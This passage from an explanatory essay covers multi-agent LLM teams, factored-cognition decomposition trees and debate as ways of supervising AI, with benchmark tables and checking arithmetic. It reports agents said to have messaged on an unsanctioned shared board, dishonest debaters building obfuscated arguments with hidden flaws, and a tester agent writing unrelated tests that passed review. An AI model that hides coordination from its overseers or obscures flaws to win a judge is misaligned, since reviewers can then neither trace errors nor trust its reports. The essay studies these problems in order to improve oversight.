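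For the first two tasks, the researchers allowed enough rounds for a message to cross the network twice, plus one more. That gives three rounds in an open network, and would give nine in the thirteen-worker tree from the transit example, where the two most distant workers are four steps apart. The researchers tested networks of up to 100 agents. The best models did well on small networks but got worse as the networks grew.

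*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared a star (another name for a hub), a chain, a tree and an open network on jobs that included writing research proposals, building in Minecraft, coding together and bargaining. The open network did best on the research proposals, which makes sense because each part of a proposal affects the others and there is no single correct answer. The models were much weaker than those in the later studies, and GPT-4o-mini scored highest on average. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), adding agents could lower performance in *MultiAgentBench*'s tests.

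### Would newer models give the same results?

Kim and colleagues checked some of their results on three models they had not used before, each answering the same 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | Single agent | Silent team | Hub | Hub with sibling links | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% | 39% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 40% | 44% | 44% | 50% |
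| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The hub with sibling links was never better than the plain hub, and with two of the models it was eight or nine questions worse. This agrees with the earlier results, although differences of a few questions could be chance. Whether a hub or an open network did better depended on the model. The check used one benchmark, and newer models have come out since, so it doesn't settle how the strongest current models would do on other kinds of task.

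Kim and colleagues infer more generally that teams stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks, because there is less left to gain and the coordination overhead stays the same. If they are right, better models will need teams for fewer of today's tasks. On the two benchmarks with software faults and typed commands, this rule matched 94% of model-benchmark combinations.

The statistical evidence for the rule is weaker than the paper suggests. Its formula for predicting success includes one term for how well a single agent does on the task and another for how that changes the effect of adding agents. The second term, which expresses the rule, is no longer significant when the paper accounts for all its results coming from only six benchmarks (p = 0.105). The first term remains significant, but it shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for a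 team.

The full formula explains about 37% of the variation in results. A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%, so the detailed measures of how teams communicate added almost nothing. Kim and colleagues report that the formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations of task and model they held back. But for the three newer models, the hub with sibling links never did best, although the formula predicted it would.

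None of these experiments tests a deep decomposition tree. Kim and colleagues' hubs have one level of workers, so a fact never has to pass through more than one agent to reach a sibling. Huang and colleagues' tree has three levels below the top, but every agent receives the whole question, and the agents at the bottom offer complete answers for others to compare. Estimates of how losses grow with depth, as a fact crosses several branches through workers who don't know it matters, still come mostly from calculation.

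## Does a strict tree make the work easier to check?

The experiments with agent teams used tasks with known solutions, so the researchers could count the right answers. Factored cognition is a proposal for questions whose answers nobody can look up, so a person can judge an answer only by examining the work behind it. The main argument for forbidding sibling messages is that the work becomes easier to examine.

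### What a checker has to read

In a strict tree, a worker's answer depends on the question it received and the answers its children gave. A checker who has these can judge the answer without knowing anything else about the problem. In the transit example, the worker on cost received one question, sent three subquestions, read three answers and wrote its own, eight short texts in all. A grandchild has only two, its question and its answer. Thirteen checkers could check the whole tree at the same time, and none would need to understand public transport as a whole.

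The tree also helps a checker find where an error began. If the final answer is wrong, either the top worker combined its children's answers badly or at least one of those answers was wrong. If a child's answer was wrong, the checker opens that child's workspace and repeats the check. The search ends after at most three workspaces, even in Ought's tree of 10,101 workers, because that tree also has only two layers below the top. But at each step the checker has to recognise which answer is wrong.

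Messages between siblings give a checker more to read. In the example where eight siblings each write a 500-token message in each of three rounds, a checker may have to read all 12,000 tokens to judge any one sibling's final answer. The fault for a worker's bad decision can also lie with a sibling that gave it bad information.

A checker needs a standard for judging the work as well as a record of it. Ought's rule that each worker should help whoever asked it provides that standard, because the checker can compare the answer with the question. If the database worker could also edit the server worker's code, the checker couldn't tell from the database worker's question what a good edit was, which is why Ought avoids such changes. Some tasks require workers to change something outside the tree, such as a computer they are operating. For these, Ought suggests a pointer that workers can't copy.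 A worker that passes it on loses access, so only one worker at a time can act on the computer.

### When three siblings agree

Siblings who can't talk can also give a parent separate opinions. Suppose a parent puts the same yes-or-no question to three children, each of whom is wrong 20% of the time, and accepts the majority answer. If their errors are unrelated, exactly two are wrong 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of the time and all three are wrong 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, so the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If two of the children copy the third, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single child.

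Copies of a model fall in between, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The table applies Huang and colleagues' averages for silent and debating agents to the three children. The simplifying assumption is that the correlation of 0.35 between silent agents means the children all give the same answer 35% of the time and make mistakes independently the rest of the time.

| The three children | Each one is wrong | The majority is wrong | Wrong when all three agree |
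|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 20% | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| Copies that never talk | 20% | 13.8% | 10.9% |
| Copies that debate | 15.3% | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| Two copy the third | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Banning messages between children therefore gives a parent much less than three independent opinions. In these results, the copies that debate do slightly better than the silent ones, though Huang and colleagues used small models, and debate may help stronger models less. Children who cannot talk can also share an error from their parent, for example if the question wrongly says that every customer has a number.

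The ban still means a checker doesn't have to find out who had heard whose answer, a task most participants in Fränken and colleagues' fish experiments did not do well.

### What checking requires

A person can check a piece of reasoning step by step if three conditions hold:

1. The record contains everything each worker read before it answered.
2. Each check is small enough for the checker to finish.
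3. No answer depends on itself, directly or through other answers.

A strict tree meets these conditions by construction. The software gives each worker only the question and the children's answers, so the transcript contains every input. If workers use pointers, the software can record which ones they opened. Limits on message length keep each check small. Answers only travel upward, so a child's answer can't depend on the answer its parent later builds from it.

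The rule against circular answers matters because such answers can pass every local check. Suppose the server worker stores customer numbers as integers because the database worker's notes mention integers, and the database worker wrote "integers" because it had seen the server code. Each decision looks reasonable given what the worker read, but neither worker looked at a real customer number.

A network with sibling links can meet the same conditions if the software logs every message and treats each one as a separate step that depends only on earlier steps. Suppose the database worker proposes a format, the server worker objects, the database worker revises it, and the server worker confirms. These four messages form a line, even though the workers talk back and forth. Computer scientists call a structure like this a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead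 back to where they started. A tree is one kind of directed acyclic graph. In the integer example, the log would show which worker mentioned integers first, and that it had no reason to.

A logged network gives the checker more to read. When two workers settle one format, this is a few extra messages. With the eight siblings, a third-round message may depend on everything in the first two rounds, which is 8 × 2 × 500 = 8,000 tokens. A shared workspace can also meet the conditions if it keeps every old version of an entry and records who read which version.

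Unrecorded talk breaks the condition that the record contains every input. If the database worker tells the server worker about the letters through an unlogged channel, the checker sees the server worker store customer numbers as text for no apparent reason. If the message was wrong, the checker will blame the server worker for the database worker's mistake. The men in the Bank Wiring room hid their real output from their superiors in a similar way. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned shared board in July 2026. The software therefore has to block or record every route between the workers that is outside the tree.

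### Every check passes and the answer is wrong

Suppose the ridership forecaster in the transit example assumes that buses will run every five minutes, and the maintenance estimator assumes every fifteen. Both assumptions are sensible. The two workers' parents pass on only the totals, and the worker at the top correctly compares passengers with costs. The comparison is worthless, but all thirteen checks pass because no workspace contains both assumptions.

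Ought warns that as a tree grows, it may fail even though no worker does anything that looks like a mistake from its own position, because nobody sees the whole. To find the clash over the buses, somebody has to compare work from different branches. The nine grandchildren form 27 pairs with different parents, which one person could check, but the 10,000 workers at the bottom of Ought's tree form 49.5 million such pairs.

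*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a team of software agents was building a file-transfer tool. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a way to verify incomplete files. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them as correct. Read on their own, the tests and that review make sense. A strict tree might have prevented this failure, because the checker would have read the tester's answer next to the reviewer's request. It would not help in the bus example, where every answer fits its question.

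Errors also become more likely as the tree grows. If each worker is right 99% of the time and the final answer is right only if they all are, a tree of thirteen workers succeeds 88% of the time. A tree of 10,101 workers would almost never succeed. The reliability of a large tree therefore depends on how many workers can be wrong without making the final answer wrong.

### Convincing messages

Wentworth described an error that arises when workers choose what to pass on. A worker far down the tree ignores its question, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and adds a persuasive argument. The worker above it thinks this is too important to leave out, and so does the next one up. How far the message travels depends on how convincing it is, whether or not it is true.

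Even if messages of this kind are rare, a very large tree will contain many of them, and they compete with one another on the way up. Suppose each worker passes on a gripping claim 90% of the time and a dull one 50% of the time. After five levels, the gripping claim has a 59% chance of arriving and the dull one a 3% chance. Wentworth stressed that this can happen even if every worker means well. He added that people tend to play down evidence against their own answers, which makes those answers more convincing to the next reader.

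A checker can reject any answer that doesn't address its question. A wrong answer that is relevant and convincing is harder to stop, because each worker who passed it on made a defensible choice. A strict tree at least limits how such an answer can spread, because siblings can't pass it to each other.

Wentworth's argument is plausible, but nobody in the discussion offered an experiment that tested it. Shah agreed that this could become a major problem, but didn't think there was good evidence from real organizations that it alone makes teams not worthwhile. Wentworth thought, without much confidence, that a society of his own copies would probably watch for such messages, and he was much more pessimistic about most other people. He was more hopeful about workers who could run experiments, since a test can refute even a persuasive claim.

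### Flaws that nobody can locate

In debate, a related proposal for supervising AI systems, two systems argue about an answer and a person judges. One debater supports its answer with smaller claims, the debaters pick one to examine, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the person can judge. Supporters of debate hoped that a debater who knew an answer was wrong could lead the judge to the flaw, much as a checker traces blame down a tree.

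Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this often fails. In tests of debate with human debaters and judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even for someone who knew it was there. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of smaller numbers, though nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who wants to claim that it has no prime factors picks some number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can show that at least one of these two claims is false, because quick tests can tell whether a number is prime. But to say reliably which claim is false, she would have to find the factors. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting the claims into smaller ranges, almost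 every range a judge looks at will contain no factors.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. They were more worried by their experiments on physics questions, such as how an iceberg behaves, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After ten rounds, a debater with a wrong answer will have made about five false claims without knowing which ones they are.

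Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones, because many of them are also long and would collapse if one step were wrong. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a small claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. They suspected the problem limits amplification as well as debate. In a decomposition tree, blame tracing would fail, because the checker might know the final answer is wrong and still find nothing wrong with any child's answer. If one of a thousand steps is flawed, checking 20 at random finds it only 2% of the time.

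Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong.

### Arguments that survive small errors

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, responded by changing who has to find the flaw. Alice defends an answer by splitting it into smaller claims, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If she has hidden a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can choose cautious estimates, and she can't reliably point to one that is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this on average with computation comparable to Alice's.

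Under this protocol, an honest debater can lose with a correct answer. To be sure of winning with one, Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. Suppose a conclusion needs 50 unrelated claims to be true. If each is 99% likely, the conclusion is 61% likely, but if each is 97% likely, the conclusion is only 22% likely. If every argument Alice can find for a correct answer is this delicate, the judge will reject the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't tell delicate true arguments from delicate false ones. They also report that they have corrected an error in how the main theorem of an earlier preprint defined stability.

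Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the 2025 protocol, show more directly in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* which arguments are easy to check. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it.

- If Alice says that 66 papers support the claim and it is actually false, at least 17 of the 66 don't. Bob can pick one of them at random and has at least a one in four chance of catching her. Ten picks would catch her about 94% of the time.
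- If Alice says that 50 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn it, so Bob has to check all 50 to be sure.

In their protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument depends too heavily on individual claims. Otherwise he picks one claim, and she has to defend it in the same way. Suppose an argument has three levels, with 99 smaller claims under each claim, which makes 970,299 at the bottom. If every level is as robust as the example with 66 papers, each run of the debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false answer. The person judges one claim per run, so judging about 300 claims would catch it 99% of the time.

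Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same problem if it treats human judgment as a black box, using a person's answers to questions without relying on any assumptions about how she reaches them. To check more delicate arguments, designers will have to learn something about human judgment that these protocols don't use.

How easy a decomposition tree is to check depends on how the parent combines its children's answers. Spot-checking is easy when the parent asks many children the same kind of question and accepts a two-thirds majority. It is not easy when the parent splits a program into 50 parts that have to fit together, even if nobody sends messages outside the tree. People can often test a program as a whole, but this is harder with a forecast or a policy recommendation.

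### Locating faults in agent teams

When an agent team fails, knowing who was supposed to send messages to whom can help explain why, even if the team isn't a tree. Liu and colleagues built a system called MAScope to test this. They used 851 transcripts already labeled for 14 kinds of failure, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to verify the result. Each team was organized as a chain of stages, a hub, or a shared pool of messages.

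MAScope works in two stages. In the first, a language model reads the transcript and lists who sent information to whom, citing the passages that show it. Simple rules check those citations, and the model then names the topology. In the second, another model diagnoses the failure using the transcript, the topology, how often each kind of failure occurs in that topology, and a short description of what typically goes wrong there.

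Liu and colleagues graded the diagnoses with an F1 score, which is 1 if the model finds every failure and reports no false ones. They averaged it over the 14 kinds of failure. They also tested the system on 961 transcripts in which they had planted the faults.

| Model and transcripts | Transcript only | Transcript and correct topology |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-mini, original transcripts | 0.173 | 0.350 |
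| GPT-5.4, original transcripts | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| gpt-mini, planted faults | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.4, planted faults | 0.320 | 0.356 |

The information doubled the smaller model's score on the original transcripts, bringing it close to GPT-5.4's. When MAScope had to work out the topology itself, the smaller model still scored 0.346. Liu and colleagues estimate that diagnosing 1,000 transcripts from one team this way costs about 6% as much as using GPT-5.4 for each.

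Different topologies also tended to fail in different ways, and the association was far too strong to be chance. Chains lost information between stages, hubs had trouble verifying results, and agents with a shared pool misread what others had written or strayed from the task. However, each topology in the original transcripts came from a single software framework. All the hubs, for example, were built with Magentic, so the association may partly reflect how Magentic works. The smaller model gained much less on the planted faults than on the original transcripts, which fits that explanation, but GPT-5.4 gained slightly more. MAScope also identifies the kind of failure but not the agent that caused it, and even the best score is far from reliable.

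MAScope identified the topology correctly in 94% of the original transcripts. In a separate set of 408 transcripts, where all four topologies (including an open network) ran on the same software, it was right 76% of the time. It did worst on shared pools, at 57%, perhaps because an agent can read an entry without sending a message. Logging who read each entry, as well as who wrote it, would remove some of the guesswork.
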